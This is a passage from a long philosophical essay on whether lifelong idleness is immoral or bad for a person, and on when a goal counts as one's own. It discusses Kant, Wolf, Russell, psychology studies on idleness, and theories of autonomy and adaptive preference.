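Another man lies in his hammock because it was closer than the house. He doesn't enjoy it, but he has no wish to go anywhere else. He is apathetic, and the unwell idler may be too. Naked Capitalism's *The Ancient Roots of Doing Nothing* (2021) describes an old distinction between beneficial *otium*, the Roman counterpart of Greek leisure, and reprehensible *accidia*, or sloth.

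The sixth person is idle. She has nothing to do, has arranged things that way and likes it. She isn't gathering strength, improving her mind or avoiding a task, and if she is reading a novel, she won't mind if she never finishes it. J. S. Russell (2022), in *Idleness as Play and Leisure*, reports that people assume he is writing about a vice until he mentions unhurried breakfasts, pottering in the garden and long baths, and then realise that they already value idleness. His examples suggest that most people want some idleness for its own sake, though few would want 25 years of it.

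### Kant on letting talents rust

The best-known argument that idleness is immoral comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant imagines a man with a talent that, with some work, would make him useful for all sorts of purposes. The man is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself, but he asks whether neglecting his talent agrees with his duty.

Kant tests the man's maxim, the principle he acts on, which here is roughly "I will neglect my gifts and live for pleasure." He asks whether the man could will this maxim as a universal law of nature, so that everyone followed it. Some maxims fail because nobody can conceive of a world where everyone follows them. If everyone short of money made false promises to repay loans, nobody would believe the promises, so nobody could borrow by making one.

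A world of idlers is conceivable. People would still eat, sleep and have children, and Kant thinks the "South Sea Islanders" already live like this. But he claims that no rational person could will such a world, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, since they are useful for all kinds of possible aims. A person who willed a world of idlers would therefore will both that people develop their talents and that nobody does.

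The word "all" is an obvious weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* notes that nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, so reason can require only a sensible selection. A surgeon who neglects her gift for the cello isn't irrational. Imagining everyone copying the man is also unnecessary to the argument, because if reason does require people to develop their talents, he is irrational already. And being irrational wouldn't by itself make him immoral.

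The encyclopedia's repair starts from the premise that everyone wants to be happy, including this man, whose maxim aims at enjoyment. Happiness depends on developed talents, both one's own and other people's. An evening at the piano, for example, requires someone who has learned to play and others who have built pianos and written music. Anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means. The man therefore can't will a world in which nobody ever develops a talent, because that world would lack most of what he wants to enjoy.

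The repaired argument is better, but it rules out only a policy of neglecting every talent for life. The contented idler's maxim is to work full time for fifteen years and then stop. Suppose everyone worked for the first 15 of the 40 years between ages 25 and 65. If there were equal numbers of people at each age, 15 out of every 40 would be at work at any time. At 40 hours a week each, that averages 15 hours a week per person, which on her figures is just enough to cover everyone's living costs. People would have to work somewhat longer to support children and the old, and there would be no surgeons with thirty years' experience, but she could want to live in that world without contradicting herself.

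The Kant scholar Allen Wood raised another objection, which Duindam explains and accepts in *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law*. Even if Kant has shown that the man may not refuse on principle to develop himself, it doesn't follow that he must make self-development one of his aims. He could have no policy about it at all, like someone who never thinks about his talents.

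Duindam therefore asks instead whether anyone could rationally fail to want self-development. Everyone who has aims wants to achieve them, and Duindam argues that this includes the aims they will have in future. Because people don't know what those aims will be, they must keep their minds and bodies fit for whatever they may come to want, as Kant recommended in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

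This is good advice for the contented idler. If she decides at fifty that she wants to teach, or if her money runs short, she will be glad that she looked after her health and kept up her French. But she could do both and still be idle for most of the week, and Duindam acknowledges that self-development need not be anyone's only pursuit. She also probably does not have to want all of her future aims to succeed. At forty, she can reasonably accept that she will not be able to become a surgeon at fifty, even if she would like to by then.

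Kant's second argument rests on the principle that people must treat humanity, in themselves as well as in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means chiefly the capacity to set aims and pursue them rationally. He concedes that people who neglect their talents may preserve this capacity, but objects that they do nothing to advance it, and that nature intends them to. Few philosophers now believe that nature intends anything, so Kant's followers need another reason why people must cultivate the capacity and not simply avoid damaging it.

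In both arguments, the duty is what Kant calls "wide", meaning it doesn't specify how much people must do or when. He condemns a life devoted entirely to enjoyment but doesn't object to an idle afternoon.

*Kant's Four Examples* (Mensch, 2024) traces Kant's remark about the islanders to the travel books that followed Captain Cook's voyages. In a review published the same year as the remark, Kant asked what would be lost if happy sheep and cattle occupied Tahiti instead of people who were merely enjoying themselves. In 1788 he claimed that Africans and Indians inherit a weaker drive to work, and in that discussion he favoured a pro-slavery writer over an abolitionist. Kant's argument doesn't depend on the islanders, so these prejudices don't refute it. But they do discredit his only example of a society of idlers. Pacific peoples had settled islands thousands of kilometres apart by navigating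 the open ocean, which takes highly developed talents.

### The Blob and the dreamer

Susan Wolf, whose objection differs from Kant's, argues that some idle lives lack meaning. In her essay "The Meanings of Lives", summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life*, she describes the Blob, who spends day after day watching sitcoms and drinking beer in a state of "hazy passivity". She expects readers to agree that this life is meaningless, however pleasant it feels.

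To work out what the Blob lacks, Wolf compares him with other people whose lives seem meaningless. One is a pig farmer who spends his profits on land, grows corn there to raise a larger herd, and then spends the larger profits on land again. He is active, but his work seems pointless. Another is a scientist who spends her career on a valuable problem, only for someone else to announce the answer weeks before she would have found it. Wolf concludes that a meaningful life requires active engagement in projects of positive value, with at least some success.

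Susan Wolf uses "project" broadly enough to include friendships and other continuing involvements. A bored housewife who goes through the motions isn't engaged, even if she is busy all day. A project must also have value regardless of what the person believes about it. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) sums up the idea by saying that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it.

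On this account, hard work doesn't guarantee a meaningful life, since the pig farmer's life is no more meaningful than the Blob's. An idle life can also be meaningful. The contented idler may spend her free days with friends she loves, or watching birds closely enough to tell one from another. Wolf would count these as projects, although the idler wouldn't, because she isn't trying to achieve anything through them. This defence doesn't cover an idler who only ever watches television.

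It is harder to explain why a meaningless life is bad for someone who is content with it. Wolf accepts that the Blob may feel better than a tortured artist does, but she argues that his life doesn't fit the facts. Each person is a speck in the universe, and the Blob's satisfaction is especially important only from his own viewpoint. By devoting his whole life to it, he acts as if nothing else mattered. She compares this mistake to that of someone who sees no reason to care about other people's pain and so acts as if it weren't real.

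An idler can reply that spending her time pleasantly doesn't commit her to any such belief, just as a man who buys himself lunch needn't think that only his own hunger matters. The MIT handout adds that if the idler's satisfaction counts for little because she is a speck, the people and causes she might serve instead are specks too. Wolf could answer that what matters is whether the value comes from outside the person, not how large anything is. But then the size of the universe adds little to her case, which rests on the judgment that a self-absorbed life is bad for the person living it. That judgment is plausible for the Blob but much less so for an idler who is good company.

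*Good Life without Happiness* (2022), an article in the journal *Humanities*, considers a more imaginative kind of passivity. The Portuguese writer Fernando Pessoa claimed that a dreamer's life means more than an active one because anything can happen in dreams. The article argues in reply that a good life must be one's own, as a painting belongs to the painter who signs it. Nobody can sign a dream, because others can have the same one. Countless people have dreamed of Marilyn Monroe, whereas students who paint the same model all produce different paintings. The article adds that dreams are fleeting and do nobody any good.

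On this view, a good life requires activity, but activity is not enough. Monks who follow a strict rule are busy from morning to night, but according to the article their lives are not good by secular standards, partly because the rule decides everything for them.

The comparison between dreams and paintings is unfair because it counts two students' pictures of one model as two paintings but two people's dreams of Monroe as one dream. Two people with identical headaches still have two headaches, one each. According to the article, people can also copy one another's plans, yet a good life should follow a personal plan. If a plan can be a person's own even though others share it, so can a daydream.

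A stronger objection is that dreams do nobody any good, but this applies only to someone who does nothing except dream. Pessoa wrote his dreams down, and people still read them.

### Defending idleness for its benefits

In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), Bertrand Russell imagines a factory whose workers make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day. Someone then invents a way to make twice as many pins with the same effort. Russell says that in a sensible world, everyone would work four hours instead. In practice, half the workers lose their jobs and the rest remain overworked at eight hours a day. He blames this partly on the belief that work is virtuous.

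In *Bertrand Russell's Idleness*, Brian O'Connor distinguishes two ways to argue for idleness. Reformists want people to work less so they can enjoy the benefits of leisure, while abolitionists want idleness to free people from the obsession with making something of themselves. Russell sounds like an abolitionist when he hopes his essay will persuade good young men "to do nothing", but his reasons are mostly reformist. He wants education to give people tastes that let them use their free time intelligently, and he credits the leisured class of the past with developing the arts and sciences. O'Connor concludes that Russell is praising leisure rather than idleness.

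That seems right, although Russell also complains that modern people think everything should be done for the sake of something else. He values some activities for themselves, such as painting and scientific curiosity, but these are closer to what the judge is doing in his hammock than to lying there with nothing in mind.

Robert Louis Stevenson's *An Apology for Idlers* (1877) is more sympathetic to idling. Stevenson says that idlers do a great deal that respectable people fail to recognise. A truant beside a stream learns things that no school teaches, and a happy person does others good by being among them. He feels sorry for busy people who have no curiosity outside their work and go blank if they have to wait an hour for a train. So he too defends idleness mainly by its results, though one is the idler's own happiness, which he thinks people have a duty to seek.

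Other writers also treat idleness as useful. Buckingham explains in *The Opposite of Work* that the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi* recommends being as useless as possible, because useless things escape the harm that comes to useful ones and live out their years. The economist Thorstein Veblen, a critic of leisure, thought that the rich use it to display their status. Someone who wants free time so that her neighbours will envy her has their envy as her goal, and would presumably go back to work if work became more fashionable.

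O'Connor's own argument is more radical. In The Philosopher's *Idleness and Society*, an interview about his book *Idleness* (2018), he says that Kant's remark about the islanders first drew him to the subject. He thinks Kant relies on a "worthiness myth", the idea that people must make themselves worthy of their own humanity. Becoming worthy takes endless effort, beyond what would satisfy a person or what anyone could reasonably expect of her. Yet it is hard to find evidence of what a fully worthy life would be. O'Connor adds that Kant wrongly ties morality to being useful. A society needs useful people to function, but in O'Connor's view that makes usefulness expedient, not moral.

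G. W. F. Hegel gave a more social account of why people work. People grow up in a community and learn to think of themselves as serving the needs of its members. By the time someone longs to be idle, society has already made her a worker, and Hegel would regard her longing as a fantasy of escape. O'Connor accepts much of this, and agrees that promoting idleness as a new way of life would be unrealistic. But if Hegel is right about how people come to value work, his account explains why they feel guilty about being idle without showing that they have done anything wrong. O'Connor also thinks this upbringing does harm, because people who have learned to measure themselves by success often feel worthless when they lose it.

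A standard isn't false just because society taught it to people, since most people also learn from others that cruelty is wrong. O'Connor's argument works better as a demand for reasons. Anyone who tells the idler that she must make something of herself has to explain why, and Kant's explanation has serious gaps. This reply is weaker against Wolf's objection, because she asks only that people care about something outside themselves, not that they excel at anything.

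None of these writers shows that idleness is worth wanting for its own sake. Russell and Stevenson defend it mainly for what it produces. O'Connor says he has no positive case for it and only doubts that there is a good argument against it. Even the abolitionist he describes wants idleness because it would remove an obstacle to happiness. Listing the benefits of something can show only that it is useful. Someone who wants idleness as a final goal can instead describe what it is like, as the contented idler does when she calls it calm and pleasant, and invite others to see the appeal. Her critics may then ask whether it really is pleasant, which is partly a question for psychologists.

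### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

In *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang argue that people dread being idle but need a reason to be busy. Jarrett's *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* (2010) reports that the researchers gave 98 students a choice about how to spend a 15-minute gap between two questionnaires. Students could hand in the first questionnaire just outside the room and wait, or deliver it to a place that was a round trip of about 15 minutes on foot. They received a chocolate either way.

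When both places offered the same chocolate, 32 per cent of the students walked, compared with 59 per cent when one place offered milk chocolate and the other dark. The researchers varied which kind was farther away, so a general preference for one kind can't explain the difference. Many students seem to have wanted to walk but needed an excuse. Those who walked also reported feeling happier during the gap than those who waited.

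That comparison alone proves little, because cheerful people may be more inclined to go for a walk. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they told each student where to go, and those sent to the far location were again happier. Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) adds that most people who only heard a description of the experiment correctly predicted that walking would be more enjoyable. So people may choose idleness even when they know they would be happier doing something else.

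Walking can lift a person's mood for reasons unrelated to being busy. In another version, students could sit still or take a bracelet apart and reassemble it, and those who worked on the bracelet were happier. But the students chose what to do, so those who worked on the bracelet may have been more cheerful to begin with. The measure of happiness is also open to question. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes the study by Hsee and colleagues on the grounds that it used no valid measure of happiness.

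The students who waited had put aside their belongings and were waiting for a questionnaire, so they had nothing to read and couldn't leave. Their idleness was different from the contented idler's, and might be more like waiting for a delayed flight.

However, Hsee suggests that many goals, including saving for a comfortable retirement, may serve partly as excuses for keeping busy. This should worry her, because if it is true of her, she enjoyed the fifteen years of saving more than she realised and will miss them once she has saved enough. It should worry her critics just as much, since their own ambitions may be excuses too.

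Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) went further in *Just think*. In 11 studies, they asked people to spend 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think. Participants typically didn't enjoy it and liked ordinary activities much more. In the best-known study, people could press a button to give themselves an electric shock that they had already felt and said they would pay to avoid. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once.

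Mind Hacks' *Do we really hate thinking so much we’d electrocute ourselves* (2014) suggests that the people who shocked themselves may have been curious. One man did it 190 times, and he was presumably thinking about the shocks. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, concluded from the original data that people do seem to enjoy sitting alone with their thoughts. If so, some of them shocked themselves while quite enjoying the experience. That is even stranger, but it doesn't show that they were desperate to escape.

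Other researchers have confirmed the less dramatic finding, that people enjoy doing things more than just thinking. FORRT's *Just think*, an entry in a database of replications, records that in 2018 Camerer and colleagues replicated a result from the paper. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people assigned to an everyday solitary activity enjoyed themselves more than people asked to entertain themselves by thinking.

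But those activities included reading and watching television, which an idle person can do. So the finding is evidence against sitting in an empty room, and perhaps against Pessoa's dreamer, but hardly against spending a long afternoon with a novel. Wilson and colleagues also thought that training might help people enjoy their own thoughts. Buttrick found that people with experience of meditation enjoyed thinking more, though meditation may not be the cause.

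A laboratory study lasting a few minutes can show how people feel when activity suddenly stops, but not whether they would eventually get used to idleness or sick of it. The contented idler's 25 years contain more than half a million free 15-minute periods. The first few may be unpleasant only because she hasn't learned how to fill them, so they are a poor sample of the rest.

### Years of free time

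Surveys come closer to measuring a way of life. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, analysed two data sets covering 35,375 Americans and found lower well-being among people with very little free time and among those with a great deal. The Washington Post's *Having too much or too little free time can be harmful* (2021) reports that the best amount was around two to five hours a day, although the researchers didn't fix an exact figure. People felt stressed below two hours, and their well-being began to fall above five, far less than the contented idler's fourteen and a half or so.

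People with whole days free include many who are ill, lonely or out of work, which may explain their lower well-being. To isolate the effect of free time, Sharif and colleagues also ran experiments asking people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours free every day for at least six months. People who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, largely because they expected to feel unproductive. The difference mostly disappeared when people imagined spending the time on things like exercise and hobbies.

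This is more of a problem for idleness than for free time in general, because the contented idler wants her hours free of productive activity as well as paid work. But these participants were predicting how they would feel. People who have always judged their days by what they got done will expect to feel bad about days when they do nothing, and O'Connor would attribute this to their upbringing. Someone who has been idle for ten years might not feel bad about it. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' advice to people tempted to give up all their obligations, which is that entire free days may leave them just as unhappy. The warning is fair as long as it is read as a possibility.

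Unemployment shows more clearly how bad free time can be, but unemployed people usually lose other things along with their work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone had depended on a textile factory that had closed. The villagers had all day to read and the library stopped charging for loans, yet the number of loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men who had nothing to hurry for walked more slowly, and many could hardly say how they had spent the day.

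The villagers had lost their income and prospects, and they hadn't wanted to stop work. The discouraged idler resembles them, even if he now says he wants to be idle. Much of what hurt the villagers doesn't apply to the contented idler, but some of it might. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, regular contact with others outside the family, a part in some shared purpose and a recognised place in society. Someone who resigns loses these too, and has to replace them or find that she can do without them.

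Hsee and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that governments might make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges. Their evidence comes from students with a short gap to fill, whereas an unemployed person hired to build a bridge would also be glad of the wages. Someone who is idle by choice has already turned down wages, so the work would offer her only the activity. To find out how people like her fare, researchers would need to follow a large group who could afford to stop work at forty and chose to, alongside a similar group who could have stopped but kept working.

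## When is a goal a person's own?

A goal is not a person's own just because they wrote it down themselves. A student who writes "become a doctor" as his life goal may only be recording what his father wants, even though nobody forced him to write it. The goal may even feel like his own, and psychologists can measure that feeling, but his father may have produced it too.

Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own aims. People don't have to invent their aims from nothing to be autonomous. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that if they did, nobody would be autonomous, because society and culture influence everyone deeply. A student may want to be a doctor because she admired her aunt, and nothing seems wrong with that. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain which influences threaten it.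 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction do, but disagree about why.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed one of the best-known answers in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A man who wants to lie on the sofa may also wish that he wanted to get up.

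Frankfurt focuses mainly on what he calls second-order volitions. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to move her to act, which is different from only wanting to have the desire. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants some other desire to win. If the craving wins, he acts on a desire that he disowns. Frankfurt calls an addict a "wanton" if he has no view about which of his desires should win. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's paper, the wanton's will isn't free either, because he has no second-order volition for it to match. A willing addict is glad that the craving moves him. Scanlon explains that he acts freely but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence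 that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. So a desire can be a person's own even if they couldn't have resisted it.

The contented idler wants to be idle and is happy for that desire to run her life, so her goal is her own by Frankfurt's test. It is harder to say whether the unwell idler's goal is her own. Frankfurt also describes someone whose second-order desires conflict so badly that he can't side with any first-order desire. Such a person becomes a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move him, as Levine recounts in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* The unwell idler may be in this state if part of her wants to care about things again and part wants everyone to leave her alone.

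### The regress objection

Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to be idle and also makes her want that desire to move her. Her desires now match in the way Frankfurt requires, but only because the hypnotist arranged it. Frankfurt could also require a third-order desire in favour of the second-order one, but the hypnotist could implant that too. Holton points out in *Frankfurt II* that the same doubt arises at every level. Either the series of desires never ends, or it ends with a desire that nothing has shown to be hers.

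Holton also questions whether second-order desires are special. He borrows an example from Jeanette Kennett, in which someone wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. This is a second-order desire, but it reveals little about who the person really is.

Frankfurt first replied that a person can stop the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's objection that this reply simply forbids anyone to go on to higher levels. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motive. This stops the regress because satisfaction is only the lack of any wish to change, not a further desire that needs support. But a skilled hypnotist could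 leave the woman satisfied, and so could depression, by leaving her without the energy to object.

Watson thought that a desire is a person's own if it agrees with her judgment of what is worth doing. These judgments are about actions, not other desires, so they don't lead to ever higher levels of desire. But people can feel estranged from their judgments too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet can't recognise herself in doing it.

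### Policies that organise a life

Michael Bratman looks for a person's point of view in her plans. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman, 2000) describes adults as agents who reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through time.

A policy is a general plan for situations of a certain kind, such as not answering work messages on Sundays. Bratman's "self-governing policies" concern which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The contented idler has such a policy if she has resolved to give job offers no weight unless her savings run short. When a former colleague offers her a job, she may feel some interest, but she doesn't treat that interest as a reason to accept.

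Bratman thinks that such policies represent her point of view because they help connect the woman who was saving at thirty with the woman who is idle at fifty. Connections like these are a large part of what makes them the same person. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency* explains that control by her intentions therefore counts as control by her. Bratman hopes this avoids the regress, since the policy gets its standing from connecting her life over time and doesn't depend on a higher desire.

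Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* reports Bratman's argument that coherence among plans is both useful and essential to governing oneself. For example, someone who plans to spend a year idle and also to master Japanese that year has no single view of what she is doing.

But people can govern themselves by abandoning a plan, too. If the idler took up teaching on an impulse at fifty and loved it, it would be strange to say teaching became her own goal only once she formed a policy about it. Bratman's test also doesn't help with the student whose father wants him to be a doctor, because he may have excellent plans for getting through medical school.

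A theory that relies on planning need not favour busy people. Millgram describes a woman with an endless list of tasks, each of which she has convincing and often urgent reasons to do. Responding to all these reasons would overwhelm her, so she governs herself partly by keeping some time free of tasks.

### How the desire arose

John Christman's test, whose conditions Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, concerns how a person came to have a desire. The desire is her own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it, either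 because she would judge it negatively or because she would recoil from it.

If the contented idler traced her wish back to her mother, who worked herself to exhaustion and told her daughter never to live for a job, she would probably be grateful for the advice, so on Christman's view the wish would be her own. If she learned instead that a bank had cultivated the wish to sell her a savings account, she might feel used and reject it. Christman's view can also explain why a desire implanted by a hypnotist is not a person's own, since most people would reject such a desire if they knew its source.

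*Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) treats Christman's approach as a different kind of response to the regress. Frankfurt and Bratman look for a certain structure in a person's attitudes, while Christman requires a certain procedure of reflection. But the same history can shape both the desire and the person who reflects on it. Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she thinks her worth depends on them. If she learned how she came to believe this, she might not object, because she has absorbed that belief so thoroughly.

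### The deferential wife

Hill's 1973 essay *Servility and self-respect* gives an example on which these theories disagree. A woman buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes, and willingly moves to another city for his career. He doesn't defer to her in other matters in exchange. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Hill finds something morally defective in servility like hers, but he also sees a difficulty, since other people seem to have no right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests.

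As Andrea Westlund observes, the wife has no mixed feelings about her role, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She can also pass Bratman's, because a policy of putting her husband's wishes first may have organised her life for decades. Whether she passes Christman's depends on how she would react to learning why she defers. If she grew up among people who all thought that wives come second, she may not mind.

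The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, by Natalie Stoljar, explains why many feminists nevertheless accept tests of this kind. The tests are content-neutral, so they don't rule out any goal because of what it is. Under them, someone can choose care for others or a strict religious life without losing her claim to run her own life, and she is protected from people who would interfere for her own good. Marilyn Friedman adds that a person may care about some things more than about her own future autonomy, but Friedman still considers a woman who embraces subservience less autonomous than one who rejects it.

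Others think the deferential wife is not autonomous, for different reasons. Benson argues that autonomous people must regard themselves as competent to answer for what they do. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental disorder. She trusts him and the medicine of her day, so she stops trusting herself. Her reasoning is intact, but she no longer thinks she is fit to direct her life. The deferential wife may have lost her sense of worth more gradually.

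In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Stoljar defends a stronger, "substantive" condition, which restricts the content of the norms a person acts on. She discusses women who took risks with contraception partly because they accepted that respectable women don't plan to have sex. Many had weighed the costs and benefits, so they could pass content-neutral tests. Stoljar argues that their choices were still not autonomous, because they were based on false and oppressive norms.

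For Marina Oshana, autonomous people have real power over the important matters in their lives. The wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". On this view, she might gain autonomy if her husband died, even if her attitudes stayed the same. A newly released prisoner who would like to return to jail can be autonomous, since nobody now controls his days. The supported idler is a borderline case, because his sister can end his way of life by withholding her 300 a week, but he can find a job if she does.

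Westlund's own test is whether a person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She contrasts two women who accept a subordinate role on religious grounds. One considers and answers her critics' questions, though she remains unconvinced by them, and the other does not. Westlund considers only the first autonomous. The deferential wife would probably fail this test, because she could defend her choices only by giving her husband's reasons.

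The main objection to Stoljar's approach is that it confuses governing oneself with governing oneself rightly. If no servile goal can be a person's own, then calling such a goal "not really hers" is another way of calling it bad. Critics of the contented idler could likewise define autonomy to exclude a wish to waste one's talents, then claim to have discovered that she never really chose idleness.

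### Two idlers, five tests

None of these philosophers wrote about the discouraged or the unwell idler, but their tests give roughly these results:

| Test | The discouraged idler | The unwell idler |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: satisfaction with the desire | His own, if he is at peace with giving up | Her own, if she is too tired to object; not if she wishes she wanted more |
| Bratman: a settled policy | His own, if he has firmly decided to stop applying for jobs | Not her own, since she has decided nothing |
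| Christman: no alienation from its history | Not his own, if he would be bitter about how he lost interest in work | Not her own, if depression is distorting her reflection |
| Benson: a sense of one's own worth | Not his own, if the rejections destroyed his confidence | Not her own, if she feels unfit to decide anything |
| Oshana: control over one's life | He lacks autonomy if other people's refusals leave him no real control | Depends on her circumstances and on whether she can still reason competently |

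The discouraged man could pass Bratman's test because he has a firm policy, but fail Christman's because he adopted it as a result of a history he resents. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that such disagreements arise because autonomy has several dimensions. In her terms, the man may govern himself well with the skills he has, yet lack the opportunities he needs to determine the course of his life. He may also no longer see himself as entitled to decide. This account seems more informative than a single yes or no, but it leaves open how much of each dimension he needs for his goal to be his own.

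Under Sarah Buss's simpler test, people govern themselves unless an affliction such as depression, severe anxiety or exhaustion distorts their reasoning. The unwell idler fails this test, but the discouraged idler and the deferential wife generally pass. The test fits the common view that doctors should treat a depressed patient's "I want nothing" with caution. But an ill person can still have goals of her own. If the unwell idler still wants to see her daughter on Sundays, that wish may be as much her own as it ever was.

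### The fox and the grapes

The discouraged idler stopped wanting work when he couldn't get it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster calls this kind of change adaptive preference formation, after the fable of a fox who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. An adaptive preference is one shaped by a lack of better options. Elster thinks such preferences form unconsciously and spare people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have.

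In the usual version of the fable, the fox also tells himself that the grapes are sour. A test based on fully informed desires would correct that false belief. But the fox might know that the grapes are sweet and still have lost his appetite for them. Elster worries about theories that measure how well society treats people by whether they get what they want. By this measure, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them does him no harm, and employers who turn the discouraged man away harm him less and less as he loses interest in working.

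Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own character, which he regards as compatible with autonomy. A Stoic who trains himself to care less about money knows what he is doing and why. The contented idler may have done something similar when she learned to live on 300 a week. Elster observes that people who adapt tend to belittle what they can't have, whereas people who plan their characters tend to find more to like in what they can have. The discouraged man sounds like the fox if he says that only fools have jobs, and is closer to the Stoic if he has set out to enjoy his mornings in the park, though he may well be doing both.

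Elster also gives a condition sufficient to rule out sour grapes. If someone wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity hasn't shaped the want. The contented idler could go back to work, so her wish for idleness meets the condition. The discouraged man's wish does not, but this doesn't prove that it is adaptive, because he might have come to prefer idleness even if employers had been eager to hire him.

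### Whether deprived people's preferences count

Martha Nussbaum applies the idea of adaptive preferences to poverty and the treatment of women. She describes Vasanti, a poor woman in India who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum also cites Amartya Sen's discussion of a 1944 survey near Calcutta, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows had probably learned to expect less, since they are unlikely to have been so much healthier.

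Nussbaum concludes that what deprived people say they want is a poor guide to what their society owes them, which is one reason she relies on a list of capabilities. But she doesn't think all adaptation is bad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish when they learn they can't, and are probably better off. To explain why Vasanti's resignation is worse than the child's, Nussbaum has to say that a life without violence is something people ought to have. Her objection is then largely about what Vasanti is missing, whether or not the preference is Vasanti's own.

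Vasanti also differs from the fox in that she never stopped wanting the beatings to end, though she didn't expect any better. Another woman might stay with a violent husband because she would lose her home and children if she left. Her desires may not have adapted at all, since she may have chosen the least bad option while wanting something else.

Serene Khader objects to treating such people as if they had lost the ability to choose. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. A preference can meet this definition and still be autonomous. Uma Narayan gives the example of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They know this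 limits their education and movement, but they value the modesty and standing it gives them. Narayan warns against treating women like these as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

Outsiders who call a person's preference adaptive, and so not really her own, can use that as an excuse to ignore what she tells them about her life. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, raises a related problem for theories like Oshana's, on which autonomy requires decent social conditions. If respect for autonomy is what limits paternalism, such theories give the least protection to people in the worst conditions, who would lose their claim to decide among the few options they have left.

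Nussbaum and Khader can both recommend offering people better options and then finding out what they want. If the patient employer offers the discouraged man a job and he takes it at once, he probably never stopped wanting to work and had only made a reasonable decision to stop applying. If he hesitates but comes to enjoy the job, his lack of interest was probably adaptive. If he leaves after six months in good conditions and is glad to be idle again, there is a much stronger case that idleness is his own goal. Even that isn't conclusive, because a man who has expected failure for twenty years may need more than six months to stop expecting it.

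### Goals a person does not yet understand

Many of these tests depend in some way on whether a person stands by her goal. Someone who has just taken up a goal may not understand it well enough to know whether she does. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. The music still tends to bore her, so she may get through a symphony by promising herself chocolate or thinking about impressing her teacher. She doesn't regard these as the real reasons to listen, but she can't yet tell from her own listening what the real ones are.

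Callard calls such a person an aspirant and her reasons "proleptic", because they anticipate a value that she can't yet fully grasp. She distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious student, who takes the class only to get a good mark, already understands what he wants from it. She also distinguishes aspiration from choosing a goal to serve an existing aim, as David Schmidtz's young woman does when she takes up nursing to have a vocation. The aspirant is trying to acquire a value that her present aims don't fully support.

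Callard argues that people can help create their own values by working to acquire them. A student learning to appreciate music doesn't have to judge it by her current tastes, because she measures her efforts against the listener she hopes to become. Callard thinks people often become parents in the same way. L. A. Paul treats having a child as a choice people make without knowing what it will be like, whereas Callard thinks they learn to value family life gradually, starting before the birth and continuing after it.

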